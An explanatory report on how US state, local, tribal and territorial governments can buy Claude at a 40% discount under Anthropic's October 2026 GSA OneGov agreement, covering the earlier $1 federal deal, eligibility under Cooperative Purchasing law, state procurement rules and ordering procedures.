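# State and local government access to Claude under Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration

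## What are GSA, OneGov and the earlier $1 deal for Claude?

Claude is an AI model that reads and writes text and computer code. Anthropic, the American company that develops it, sells it to businesses and governments. Governments can buy it through the General Services Administration (GSA), the US federal agency that negotiates contracts other government bodies can buy from. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic and GSA announced a 40% discount. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), the discount covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments as well as federal agencies. Anthropic's previous offer through GSA was open only to federal bodies, which paid a nominal $1.

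States and cities could get Claude before the October 2026 agreement, probably through GSA too, but they could not get the special price. Access and the special price were separate because of how GSA's contracts work.

### GSA and the Multiple Award Schedule

GSA works like a purchasing department for the federal government. It says it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts. GSA also manages federal buildings and runs shared technology services, but its purchasing role is the one relevant to Claude.

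Much of this buying goes through the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. New contractors can generally make GSA an offer to join at any time. GSA checks that the company has the money to do the work and satisfactory records of performance and integrity, and negotiates a price with it. GSA says its contracting officers decide whether a price is "fair and reasonable" by looking at competitors' contracts, past prices, current prices from other sources and corporate benchmarks. A contract lasts five years, and GSA can extend it three times by five years each, for a total of up to 20 years.

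At this point GSA has fixed prices and terms, but nobody has bought anything. Each buyer later places its own order with the company that holds the contract. This arrangement mostly saves buyers time. GSA has already evaluated the price, so a federal office ordering from the MAS can usually skip collecting cost data. It also usually doesn't have to advertise the purchase on the government's public contracting site. GSA describes MAS catalogue prices as ceilings and encourages anyone making a large purchase to ask for a lower price.

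Software firms often sell to government through a reseller, which holds a MAS contract and offers their products on it. Anthropic's reseller for the $1 deal was Carahsoft Technology Corporation.

Federal agencies are the main customers of the MAS, but state, local and tribal governments can also buy information technology and security products from it through a programme called Cooperative Purchasing. GSA (2024) gave the example of Florida, which turned to the MAS and Cooperative Purchasing when it could not find an IT solution for its fish and wildlife agency. GSA published this example in August 2024, a year before Claude was added to the MAS.

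### What OneGov adds

Under the MAS alone, two agencies can pay quite different prices for the same software, since each negotiates its own order. GSA started OneGov, a programme that negotiates one set of prices and terms with a technology company on behalf of many government buyers, to deal with this. GSA launched the programme on 29 April 2025, beginning with information technology, and said it wanted to deal directly with manufacturers rather than the resellers from which agencies had historically bought software. It pointed to a recent agreement with Google, which had temporarily cut the price of its Workspace office software by 71% for federal agencies.

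Most OneGov deals are special prices on products that buyers order through the MAS, and the ordinary rules for MAS orders still apply. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, the programme's web portal, federal agencies must still obtain quotes and document that they gave sellers a fair opportunity to compete. Resellers are also still involved, and GSA calls their role in many of the early limited-time offers an intentional transition. For Claude, Anthropic and GSA agreed a price, Carahsoft offered it on its MAS contract, and each executive branch agency placed an order with Carahsoft.

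Eligibility for OneGov prices varies by deal. In the weeks before mid-September 2026, GSA listed 23 discounts on the portal and marked most of them for federal agencies only. However, state and local governments could use the discounts on a security product from Everfox and on identity checks from ID.me, and tribal bodies could use one on Google Workspace. GSA marked the Claude deal "Federal Agencies Only", so states could not use it.

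### The products and the ways to pay for them

Government buyers encounter Claude in three forms. Claude Enterprise, which GSA and Carahsoft also call Claude for Enterprise, is Anthropic's commercial product for organisations. Staff use it to write, analyse and search, and organisations can connect it to their files and to workplace software such as Slack or Microsoft 365.

Claude for Government is a separate product authorised at the High level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, a page advertising the $1 offer, describes the product as suitable for sensitive but unclassified material, including law enforcement data and financial or legal records.

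The Claude API lets an organisation's own programs send requests to Claude and receive the answers. A benefits office, for example, might use it to build a tool that sorts incoming forms without clerks having to open Claude. GSA named only the first two products in the $1 deal.

A token is a small unit of text that an AI model reads or writes, often a word or a piece of one. Suppliers measure use by counting tokens. Reviewing a long contract or a large body of computer code takes many more tokens than giving a short answer to a short question.

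Consumption-based pricing means paying for the tokens actually used instead of a flat fee per user or per agency. An agency that gives 10,000 employees access to Claude would pay $1 in total at $1 per agency, or $10,000 at $1 per user. Under consumption-based pricing, if 9,900 of them never open Claude and 100 programmers run it all day, the agency pays only for the programmers' use, which may be expensive. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that businesses have been moving quickly from paying per seat to paying for consumption, and that GSA likes a price that "scales with actual use".

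### From the MAS listing to the $1 deal

GSA added Claude to the MAS on 5 August 2025, along with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The catalogue listing gave buyers what Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* called "pre-negotiated pricing and terms", but it did not make Claude nearly free.

A week later, on 12 August 2025, GSA announced a OneGov agreement that let all three branches of the federal government have both Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government for $1, for up to a year. Anthropic also promised technical help with deploying Claude. Executive branch agencies could order through the MAS. Congress and the courts had to approve the arrangement for themselves and buy through their own contracts.

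The $1 offer was less generous than GSA's announcement suggested. GSA told agencies they would have Anthropic's frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones, with continuous updates. Carahsoft repeated this in its advertisement but, further down the same page, limited access to the "Haiku and Sonnet Base Models only". Those were Anthropic's smaller models in 2025; its largest was Opus. The deal was still good value for a dollar, but federal offices that tried Claude under it did not necessarily use the best version.

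Carahsoft gave 10 August 2026 as the last day of the offer. The deal was extended twice, although the "Buy AI" page that GSA updated on 27 February 2026 named Gemini and ChatGPT but not Claude. The first extension ran to 30 September 2026, the expiry date GSA showed on the OneGov portal at the time. This is consistent with Robles (2026), *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*, which reported on 14 August that GSA had already agreed to extend some OneGov deals.

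The second extension is better documented. On 17 September GSA changed the deal's end date on its portal to 31 October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (K. Sophie Will, 2026) in FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) reported the same change that day. Will wrote that the deal was "originally" due to end on 30 September, but Carahsoft's dates show that this was already a second deadline.

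Earlier in September OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had replaced its own flat $1 deal with discounted, consumption-based pricing that lasts until the end of 2028. Anthropic made the same switch on 27 October, four days before its $1 offer was due to expire.

GSA has credited OneGov with large savings. Will quoted a total of nearly $1.7 billion, of which GSA attributed $1.4 billion to AI tools. These figures deserve some caution because, when a product costs $1, the estimated savings depend almost entirely on how much one assumes agencies would have bought at full price.

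### One dollar per agency, or per user?

Accounts of the deal differ on what the $1 covered. Will, Robles and Wilkinson all wrote that the price was $1 per user. Carahsoft wrote on its web page and in its purchase guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, that the offer was "priced per organization".

GSA has described the price as both $1 per agency and $1 per user, at different times. Its release of 12 August 2025 headed the offer "Access for $1 Per Agency" and said that every eligible agency would get both products for a nominal fee. The original price was therefore $1 per agency, which matches Carahsoft's documents with the original end date. After the end date had changed to 30 September 2026, GSA listed the price on the OneGov portal as "$1 per User".

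GSA probably meant "per user" literally, because on the same portal page it listed ChatGPT at $1 per agency, Gemini at $0.47 per agency and the search tool Perplexity at $0.25 per agency. The deal probably began at $1 per agency and had become $1 per user by the first extension, though GSA's listing doesn't date the change. The difference is trivial for a small office, and even for a department of 50,000 people, $50,000 is very little to pay for software of this kind.

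### What state and local governments could already buy

None of this helped states or cities, because the $1 price was only for the federal government under either unit. However, FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that the listing of 5 August 2025 gave "other federal, state, and local governments" access to the three companies' products at a lower price.

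The August 2025 announcements contain no plain statement that states could order Claude. GSA wrote only about federal agencies in its release on the listing, and only about the three federal branches in its release a week later. Anthropic addressed its own notice of the listing to federal departments and agencies.

FedScoop was still probably right. Claude is information technology, and states could already buy information technology from the MAS through Cooperative Purchasing, as Florida had done, so GSA did not need to announce that they could. However, Cooperative Purchasing covers only certain categories of the catalogue, and general eligibility does not prove that a particular reseller would have accepted a particular city's order for Claude in the autumn of 2025.

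State and local governments could also get Claude without going through GSA. On the day it announced the new discount, Anthropic said that roughly 500 US government organisations, including state and local bodies, were already using Claude. The October agreement made state and local governments eligible for the discount. GSA's current purchasing page, *Buy SI* (the letters stand for "super intelligence", the agency's new name for AI), lists Claude Enterprise as open to federal, state, local, territorial and tribal buyers. A year earlier, a state that managed to order Claude from the MAS would have paid the catalogue price or a lower negotiated price, while a federal agency could get the same product for $1.

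## What does the agreement offer state, local, tribal and territorial governments?

Under the October 2026 agreement, state, local, tribal and territorial governments pay 40% less for the tokens they use on Claude. They don't have to commit to a minimum amount, and the discount lasts until the end of January 2029. A state buyer can take these terms as settled, but it should get written answers about which products it can order at the discount, who sells them and whether there are charges on top of tokens, because Anthropic and GSA describe some of these points differently and leave others out.

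Most of the public information comes from Anthropic's announcement of 27 October and GSA's purchasing page, which GSA updated on 25 November. The page now mostly uses "SI" for AI, even in job titles such as "Chief SI Officer". GSA also issued a news release on 27 October. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, summarises that release and Christian Robles's report for Nextgov/FCW, a news site about government technology.

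### Does the discount really cover states?

Wilkinson wrote in FedScoop that "federal agencies" would have the 40% discount, and did not mention states or cities. A state official who read only that report might think the discount does not extend to states.

Anthropic and GSA both include state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the agreement. GSA's listing is the better evidence because GSA runs the programme and still listed them a month after the announcement.

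Wilkinson was probably following GSA's own emphasis. GSA announced its deal with OpenAI in September as an offer "for federal agencies". The deal also covered state, local and tribal governments, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's documents. Even if a city is eligible for the price, its own purchasing rules may not allow the order.

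### What the 40% comes off

On its purchasing page, GSA offers a "40% discount on tokens", and Constantin reported that GSA's news release also applied the discount to token-based usage. Anthropic describes the discount more broadly, as "a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government, and the Claude API", which sounds like 40% off the whole bill.

The two descriptions are equivalent if a government pays only for tokens. A county whose tokens would normally cost $10,000 in a month would pay $6,000. The descriptions differ if Claude Enterprise or Claude for Government also charges a fee for each user, since a discount on tokens would not reduce that fee.

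Neither Anthropic in its announcement nor GSA on its purchasing page says whether user fees are discounted, waived or charged in full. OpenAI said that under its own deal it would waive a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month and take 50% off usage. A fee of that size would cost a government with 1,000 users $180,000 a year, in addition to usage charges.

Anthropic sells Claude to governments at a price per user, or "seat". The California Governor's Office (2026) announced in June that the state's agencies and local governments could get Claude at 50% off the price per seat. Whether there are seat fees is probably the most important question for a state to ask about the GSA offer.

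GSA also doesn't say which price the Claude discount applies to, only the percentage. For a security product from Everfox, it specified 50% off the commercial list price. The Claude discount presumably applies to Anthropic's ordinary list price. A buyer can check by asking the seller for each model's price per million tokens before and after the discount.

Anthropic and GSA also haven't said, in the announcement or on the purchasing page, what happens if list prices rise. Because the discount is a percentage, the price a state pays would rise with the list price. If a model's list price went from $10 to $15 per million tokens, a state getting 40% off would pay $9 instead of $6, an increase of 50%. GSA treats the MAS catalogue price as a ceiling, which might limit such an increase, but it doesn't explain on the purchasing page how the ceiling and the discount work together.

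GSA's agreement with OpenAI includes "most-favored pricing protections", according to Bot Mutiny. Such terms usually entitle a buyer to a price at least as good as other customers get, but they would not necessarily prevent a general price rise. GSA doesn't list any such protections for Claude on its purchasing page.

### No minimum, and an end date in January 2029

Anthropic says agencies have no minimum spend commitment. Wilkinson reported that GSA said there was no minimum purchase either, so a small town could place a small order. The word "agencies" probably isn't limited to federal ones, since Anthropic also uses it for state bodies in Utah.

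The discount runs for 27 months, until 31 January 2029. Constantin relayed the exact end date from Robles's Nextgov/FCW report, which cited a GSA website. GSA's purchasing page gives only "until Jan 2029", which could mean the start or end of the month. Counting back 27 months from the exact date gives a start date of 1 November 2026, the day after the federal $1 offer ended. However, Anthropic told governments on 27 October that they could buy at the discount "today".

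A state that places a one-year order in December 2028, near the end of the term, may not keep the discount for the whole year unless the order says so. Under the earlier $1 deal, Carahsoft wrote that "offer and access" would both expire on the same date. The new offer may work differently, since governments pay for what they use.

### Which products, and which models?

The agreement includes Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API. The API, which matters to states that want to build Claude into their own software, was not part of the $1 deal as GSA announced it.

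GSA's purchasing page, however, lists only Claude Enterprise. GSA has probably shortened the entry, though the other two products may not yet be on sale at the discount. Its entry for OpenAI is similarly brief, listing only "ChatGPT Enterprise" and telling buyers to contact a reseller. According to Bot Mutiny, GSA's own release on that deal covered usage across ChatGPT models and offered several ways to buy them.

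All three Claude products are therefore probably available at 40% off. A state that wants Claude for Government or the API should still have the seller name the product and the discount in the quote, because GSA's public listing would not help the state much in a dispute.

Anthropic made Claude for Government generally available on 30 September, four weeks before it announced the agreement. It says the product now has nearly the same features as the commercial version, including coding and "agentic" work, in which Claude carries out a task of many steps. *Claude for Government is now generally available* lists two tools in early access, meaning before their full release: the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and Claude for Microsoft 365. Anthropic doesn't say in its October announcement whether the discount covers tools in early access.

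The agreement should offer a wider choice of models than the $1 deal, which Carahsoft had limited to the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models. According to Constantin, GSA said the new discount applies to all Claude models available to the government, but a buyer still has to find out which models those are.

At least one of Anthropic's larger models is among them. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said on 9 September that Fable 5.1 was available on the company's government platform. It is less clear whether states can order Mythos, which Constantin describes as a model that Anthropic held back for safety, even though a US federal security team has used it.

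Neither Anthropic's announcement nor GSA's purchasing page lists the models for each product. Any list would also go out of date during the 27-month deal, so buyers should ask which models are available now and whether new ones will be added at the same discount.

### Who sells Claude at the discount?

Anthropic says the discount applies when agencies "buy from us directly today" and will apply through cloud providers "in the coming months". It also says agencies can buy at the OneGov price through the MAS. GSA's only instruction to buyers is to contact a reseller.

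These accounts can both be right. By "directly", Anthropic may mean through a contract with the company itself, or by buying Anthropic's own products through a MAS reseller instead of getting Claude from a cloud company. A state that wants a contract with Anthropic itself should ask whether it would still get the GSA discount. It is safer to assume that purchases go through a reseller, because GSA and Anthropic both point to the MAS.

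Carahsoft was the only seller of the $1 deal, but GSA doesn't name a reseller in the text of its current page, so the reseller may have changed. A buyer should check who is now authorized to sell at this price.

The cloud route matters most to governments that already use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, services that let a customer's software use AI models from within its cloud account. At the time of Anthropic's announcement, these governments could not yet get the 40% discount on that use. They could wait, or buy from another seller and possibly have to rework their software and repeat their security checks.

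The cloud discount was probably not yet available on 25 November. GSA's page, updated that day, listed no cloud option for the Claude offer, and Anthropic had indicated a wait of months. The listing is weak evidence, though, because GSA shows no cloud option for ChatGPT either, even though Bot Mutiny reports that GSA's release on the OpenAI deal included cloud marketplaces. A state with a large Bedrock or Vertex AI bill should ask its cloud provider when the discount will start, and not assume that it will be applied automatically.

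### Help with putting Claude to use

Anthropic also promised a programme to help agencies introduce Claude and get more out of it. The company said that its private sector customers commonly use such programmes and that it would bring the same practices to government "in the coming weeks".

The offer is vaguest about state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what the programme includes, whether it is free, or whether a small town would get the same help as a federal department. For the California agreement, by contrast, the Governor's Office announced free training for staff, along with technical assistance and advice on workflows from Anthropic's developers.

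The promise of help is also not new, since Anthropic offered federal agencies technical support under the $1 deal. State and local governments may benefit more from it than federal agencies did, because many have few technical staff. Until Anthropic gives details, though, a state would be wise to budget for training.

### Where the rest of the terms are

The full agreement does not appear to be public. Before the new Claude deal, GSA's OneGov portal let only logged-in government users see a discount sheet with "the latest details of each agreement and how to redeem them". GSA kept more information for buyers in an online community on a site run by the US Department of Agriculture.

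The sheet on GSA's portal may well contain some of the missing answers. GSA doesn't say on the portal whether state and local officials can log in, and most of the offers were for federal agencies only when it wrote the portal's instructions. GSA invites government buyers to email its OneGov team, so a state or city that can't open the sheet can ask for the Claude terms by email.

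## Which bodies may buy through a federal contract, and under what authority?

Federal law lets almost any public body in the United States buy Claude through GSA's contracts, including state agencies, counties, cities, public school districts, public universities, tribal governments and territories. However, the buyer's own state or local law may not let it use a contract that another government negotiated, and the company selling Claude may decline the order.

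### The law behind Cooperative Purchasing

GSA buys for the executive branch under the U.S. Code's *Services for executive agencies*, and it needs separate permission from Congress to open its contracts to anyone else. Congress gave that permission for state and local governments in section 211 of the E-Government Act of 2002, now section 502(c) of title 40 of the Code.

Cooperative Purchasing began on 7 May 2003 with information technology only, according to GSA's archived *Cooperative Purchasing FAQ*. Congress later added security and law enforcement products, such as patrol boats, through the Local Preparedness Acquisition Act, and GSA opened that part of the catalogue on 19 September 2008. Cities cannot use the programme to buy goods outside these categories, such as office chairs.

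Claude comes under the information technology half. In 2002, Congress listed "software" and "services" there, alongside data processing equipment, and those two words cover an AI model that customers pay for by the token. Congress also tied the authority to "group 70", GSA's old number for information technology. GSA has since merged its separate schedules into one, and in a 2024 Federal Register rule it applied the authority to the catalogue's current Information Technology and Security and Protection categories.

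States and cities make up a small part of GSA's business. In fiscal year 2022, about 12,000 contractors reported just over $780 million in sales to non-federal buyers through all the programmes open to those buyers. That is less than 1% of the purchasing GSA says it oversees.

### Which bodies are eligible

Congress defined a state or local government as "any State, local, regional, or tribal government, or any instrumentality thereof". An instrumentality is a body that carries out public work on a government's behalf, such as a water district. The definition also names school districts and institutions of higher education.

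GSA explained in an order how it applies this and related laws (GSA 2016), and it lists eligible bodies on its website. The table shows the federal position for each kind of buyer.

| Body | Federal authority | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies | Section 502(c) | Few |
| Counties, cities and towns | Section 502(c) | Few |
| Water, emergency and other special districts | Section 502(c), as instrumentalities | Private bodies doing public work |
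| Public school districts | Section 502(c) | Charter schools |
| Public universities and colleges | Section 502(c) | Private non-profit universities |
| Tribal governments | Section 502(c), plus laws on particular tribal programmes | Tribal governments in Alaska |
| Five US territories | A separate law, 48 U.S.C. 1469e | Few |
| District of Columbia | Section 502(a) | Few |

State agencies, counties and cities are clearly eligible. GSA says on its eligibility page, updated 28 April 2026, that the departments of an eligible government are generally eligible too, so a city library shouldn't need its own approval if GSA lists the city.

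GSA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations used to contain a longer definition, which included townships, public housing agencies, councils of government and interstate bodies. GSA's proposal in the Federal Register (2023) called this definition "no longer necessary", and GSA removed it the following year. These bodies probably still qualify, since most are plainly local or regional governments or their instrumentalities. However, a housing agency can no longer prove that it is eligible just by showing that the regulation lists housing agencies.

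Special districts are usually eligible too. An earlier, undated version of GSA's eligibility page gives a municipal water district and a metropolitan 911 district as examples. GSA's *Eligibility Determinations* (2020) confirmed that hospitals that are instrumentalities of state or local governments have the same access as those governments. GSA excludes contractors and grantees of state and local governments from Cooperative Purchasing, so a charity that runs a clinic for a county under contract would not qualify. GSA (2022) also warned that non-profit status alone does not make an organization eligible.

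Public school districts are eligible, but the undated GSA page excludes private and charter schools. The exclusion of charter schools is debatable because some states treat a charter school as its own "local educational agency", the term Congress used for school districts. Such a school could argue that the statute covers it, but it should get an answer from GSA before relying on that argument.

Private universities have a weaker case because section 502(c) mentions colleges only as examples of government instrumentalities, and a private university is not one. GSA's example is "a public institution of higher education". However, Congress took its definition of higher education from another law, which covers private non-profit colleges as well as public ones.

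Section 502(c) covers federally recognised tribes in the continental United States outside Alaska. In Alaska, it instead covers the regional and village corporations created under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act. These corporations are separate from Alaska's tribal governments, so it is unclear whether the governments themselves can use Cooperative Purchasing. GSA's list of eligible tribal bodies includes "Federally recognized Indian tribes" with no exception for Alaska, but the list covers every legal route to GSA's contracts, not only Cooperative Purchasing.

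A tribe or tribal organisation that runs a federal programme under the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act can buy from GSA for that programme. Tribal housing bodies and tribally controlled schools have similar rights under other laws. These rights depend on what the purchase is for, so a tribe that runs a health clinic under a self-determination contract could use them to buy Claude for the clinic, but would need Cooperative Purchasing to buy it for its tax office. Anthropic extended its discount to tribal "governments", so a tribal organisation that isn't a government should ask whether it gets the lower price.

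Section 502(c) doesn't mention territories. Puerto Rico, Guam, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands have access under a separate law, and according to an undated GSA page, they can use the full Multiple Award Schedule (MAS). On paper, this gives them broader access than the states. The District of Columbia also has broader access than the states, because GSA must serve it on request where practicable but "may" open its contracts to states.

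A body that isn't on GSA's lists can email the agency for a decision on its eligibility. GSA can restrict a non-federal buyer's access, for example if the buyer breaks the programme's rules.

### The buyer's own law

If a city is eligible under federal law, GSA will let it use the contract, but the city must also have the power to do so under its own law.

The usual difficulty is competitive bidding. States generally require public bodies to seek bids for larger purchases, but a city that orders from the MAS uses a contract that GSA negotiated. Federal law treats a federal agency's purchase as competitive when the agency follows GSA's ordering procedures. States and cities don't get this benefit automatically, and GSA told them in its FAQ to meet the competition requirements in their own regulations.

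Section 271.103 of the Texas Local Government Code lets local governments buy from GSA's schedules as far as federal law permits, and such a purchase satisfies state requirements to seek competitive bids.

Section 103(1-b) of New York's General Municipal Law allows local governments to buy information technology through GSA, but requires them to follow the federal ordering procedures. GSA only recommends those procedures to state and local buyers, so a New York county that skipped them could break state law without violating GSA's rules.

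In Florida, the Department of Management Services evaluates a federal contract before it authorises a state agency to use it, under section 287.042(16) of the Florida Statutes. The department must find in writing that the contract is cost-effective and the best value for the state, and it cannot rely solely on GSA's finding that a price is fair and reasonable. For information technology, it must also assess the agency's needs.

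Legislatures amend these laws, and a city charter or county code may add spending limits or approval requirements, so a purchasing office should check the current text of each before it asks for a quote. It should also check local preference rules, such as those favouring small or local businesses, because Cooperative Purchasing does not override them.

### When federal grant money pays

A state or local government can use a federal grant to buy through Cooperative Purchasing, but it has to follow the grant's rules as well as its own.

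GSA explained in its FAQ that state and local governments qualify to use its contracts because they are governments, and that their source of funding is "irrelevant". GSA's 2016 order says that federal grantees are generally ineligible, but that restriction makes sense for bodies whose only claim to access is a grant. A county could thus spend a federal public health grant on Claude through GSA, but a charity that received part of the grant from the county could not.

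GSA tells buyers using grant money to follow ordering and competition procedures that satisfy both their local regulations and the agency that gave the grant. The two sets of requirements can differ. Under the general federal grant rules (2 CFR part 200), states and, since October 2024, tribes follow the purchasing procedures they use for their own money, with some additions. Cities, counties and school districts must also meet federal competition standards.

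A Texas city could satisfy state bidding law by ordering from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule and still have to show its grant agency that it compared prices. If it doesn't, the agency may refuse to cover the cost. The city should ask the agency what it requires before ordering, and keep a record of the answer.

### The disaster, health emergency and 1122 programmes

GSA has three other programmes for state and local buyers. They are less useful for buying Claude because each restricts the purpose of a purchase, whereas Cooperative Purchasing does not restrict how or when a buyer uses the product.

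The Disaster Purchasing programme lets eligible bodies buy anything in the catalogue, but only to prepare for, respond to or recover from disasters and certain attacks. A city could perhaps buy Claude this way to help write its emergency plans. It would gain little, since it can already buy information technology through Cooperative Purchasing and use it in every department.

The Public Health Emergencies programme is available only after the US health secretary declares an emergency, and only to buyers spending federal grant money on the response. The Department of Defense's 1122 programme covers equipment for counter-drug, homeland security and emergency response work, and Claude may not count as equipment. A state also needs a certified point of contact to use the 1122 programme. The Congressional Research Service's *GSA's Federal Supply Schedule*, a briefing written during the COVID-19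 emergency, reported that only two-thirds of states were on GSA's list of contacts.

### Can the seller refuse?

States and cities do not have to buy through GSA. In section 502(c), Congress also made it voluntary for sellers to accept state and local orders.

A seller decides whether to offer Cooperative Purchasing, and for which products. GSA lists Claude as open to state and local buyers, so the current seller has presumably agreed to include it, but a buyer should confirm this.

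The seller can then accept or reject each order. Under the contract clause that GSA adopted in March 2024, the seller has five business days to reject an order "for any reason", or 24 hours if the buyer pays by purchase card. An order not rejected in time counts as accepted. GSA has been rewriting its purchasing rules in 2026, so buyers should check whether these deadlines still apply. The right to refuse is less likely to change because it comes from the statute, which only Congress can amend.

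A state can therefore get the 40% discount only if the seller accepts its order. Anthropic and GSA may have required resellers to accept every eligible order at the discount, but neither has announced such a requirement.

Refusals will probably be rare, since Anthropic wants government customers and resellers want sales. Sellers are most likely to refuse very small orders and orders with unusual legal terms. Because the agreement has no minimum spend, a village could try to order $50 of usage a month, and a reseller might decide the paperwork costs more than the sale is worth. A large city could be refused if its law requires contract terms the seller won't accept.

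Before placing an order, a buyer can reduce the risk by asking the seller to confirm in writing that it will accept a Cooperative Purchasing order at the discounted price. Once the seller accepts the order, the two have a binding contract. The seller can still refuse the next order, so a city that depends on Claude would be safer with one order covering a full year than with a new order each month.

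## How does a state or local body place an order?

To get the 40% discount, a county asks a company that sells Claude on the Multiple Award Schedule, most likely Carahsoft, for a quote, follows its own purchasing rules, and sends the company an order citing the schedule contract. Anthropic also offers the discount to governments that buy from it directly, but they give up the legal advantages of a GSA contract.

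For example, a county IT department that maintains a lot of old, undocumented software might budget $60,000 to give 20 programmers access to Claude for a year. If the discount applies to the whole bill, that budget would cover usage that normally costs $100,000.

### Confirming authority and defining the need

The county is eligible under federal law, so its purchasing office mainly has to check state law and the county code. Some states require buyers to try other sources first. Oregon, for example, tells its agencies to use Cooperative Purchasing only if the state's own priority sources can't meet the need. The agency must also determine that the product meets state requirements and is in the agency's best interest.

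The IT department should then decide what it needs Claude for. GSA advises buyers to start with a specific problem and to test a product on a small group of users before making a large purchase. It also notes that an agency may already have AI through its software or cloud accounts.

A trial would help the county decide how much to order, since token use is hard to predict from the number of users. If five programmers use $1,000 of tokens in a month at the discounted price, 20 programmers working the same way would use about $48,000 in a year. The remaining $12,000 would cover some heavier use.

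### Finding the seller, the contract and the item number

The county needs the seller's MAS contract number and the Special Item Number, GSA's code for a product category in the catalogue. GSA gives neither for Claude on its purchasing page.

Carahsoft is the obvious company to contact because it is the only seller of the $1 deal. In July 2026, it was also the only reseller Anthropic named in its answers to common questions from public sector customers.

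GSA may have authorised resellers other than Carahsoft for the new deal. Anthropic could also eventually sell through its own MAS contract, because GSA plans to move OneGov offers from resellers to direct contracts with manufacturers. GSA named Govplace as the authorised seller for the Everfox discount, and the county can ask GSA's OneGov team which sellers are authorised to offer Claude.

GSA generally puts cloud services under item number 518210C and software licences under 511210, so Claude is probably under one of these, and the seller should confirm which. The county also needs to check that the seller's contract is open to state and local buyers. According to a State of Oklahoma guide last reviewed in January 2025, it can do this by selecting the "State and Local" tile on the home page of GSA Advantage, GSA's online shopping site, and looking for contracts with the icon that marks them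 as approved for those buyers. The icon doesn't show whether the seller offers Claude at the discount, so the county still needs a quote.

### Asking for quotes

The federal procedures for ordering from the MAS used to be in subpart 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. *General Service Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviation* (Koses, 2025) moved them to subpart 538.71 of the GSAR, GSA's own regulation, effective 3 November 2025. Oregon's guidance cites the old location, so a county that follows a state guide should check which subpart the guide cites.

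GSA's *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule* calls for more competition on larger orders. For orders up to the federal "micro-purchase threshold", which rose to $15,000 in October 2025, a buyer can use any schedule contractor that can meet the need. For orders above that, up to $350,000, the buyer must compare at least three contractors or post a request on eBuy, GSA's website for requesting quotes. For larger orders, the buyer must use eBuy or approach enough contractors to expect three quotes, unless it can justify buying from only one.

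The county's $60,000 order is in the middle range. If the county were buying a clearly defined product at a fixed price, such as a subscription, it could compare three contractors' listings without asking for quotes. Claude fits this rule less clearly because the price per token may be fixed, but the total bill isn't. The county would be safer sending a written request for quotes to three contractors or posting one on eBuy.

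Fewer than three schedule contractors may sell Claude, so the county could instead describe the job and invite quotes for any suitable AI product. ChatGPT would be an obvious competitor, since GSA lists it with a 50% discount on tokens for the same buyers.

If the county asks only for Claude, it is buying what GSA calls an item "peculiar to one manufacturer". GSA's procedures require it to record why Claude is essential and why competing products would not meet the need. If the county approaches only one seller, it must also justify that choice in writing. The county could cite results from its trial, but the programmers' preference for Claude would be a weak reason by itself.

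The request should describe the work and explain how the county will choose between quotes. The county should ask each seller to state:

- the product, the MAS contract number and the item number;
- the price per million tokens for each model, before and after the discount;
- any fee per user, since Anthropic charged such fees for both Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government in July;
- whether it will accept a Cooperative Purchasing order.

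### Are the federal procedures mandatory?

GSA has been inconsistent about whether state and local buyers must follow its ordering procedures. In its guidance for these buyers as of October 2025, GSA only recommended the procedures. However, under section 538.7003 of GSA's *Part 538* (2026), purchases by non-federal bodies "shall comply" with GSA's ordering guidance. Koses also wrote that the new procedures were for "all ordering activities", a term GSA defines to include any body eligible to order.

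GSA probably doesn't expect a county to follow every step in subpart 538.71, much of which it wrote for federal officials. Those officials must, for example, publish their reasons for buying from a single seller when the order is large. But GSA can restrict a buyer's access, so the county should get three quotes where it can and keep a record of its decision, even if state law requires less.

Some of GSA's other conditions are clearly mandatory. A non-federal buyer can't order for personal use, resell what it buys without specific authorisation, or transfer its eligibility to someone else. The IT department could probably charge other county departments for their share of the tokens, since they are part of the same government, but selling spare usage to a private hospital would be resale. A consultant working for the county couldn't use the county's eligibility to buy Claude for its own business.

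### Issuing the order

The county's own rules determine who must approve the purchase. An IT director may be able to approve a $60,000 purchase in one county but need a vote of the county board in another. GSA makes sellers responsible for ensuring that only authorised representatives place orders, so the seller may ask for proof of authority.

GSA also tells buyers to put the MAS contract number on the order to confirm that they intend to buy through GSA. Without it, the seller might treat the order as an ordinary commercial sale, possibly with a different price and terms. The county should also write the 40% discount and a maximum total of $60,000 into the order.

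If several departments will buy Claude over time, the county could set up a blanket purchase agreement, which fixes the terms for repeated orders. GSA encourages but doesn't require sellers to enter into these agreements with non-federal buyers. Under the federal procedures, the buyer reviews the agreement every year to check whether it is still the best value and whether a lower price is available.

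### Which terms become part of the order?

Most of the terms in the seller's MAS contract automatically become part of the county's order. GSA's *Use of Federal Supply Schedule Contracts by Eligible Non-Federal Entities* (2024) sets out the relevant clause, 552.238-114. GSA's October 2025 guidance gave the clause's number as 552.238-79, but GSA now uses that number for a clause on cancellation.

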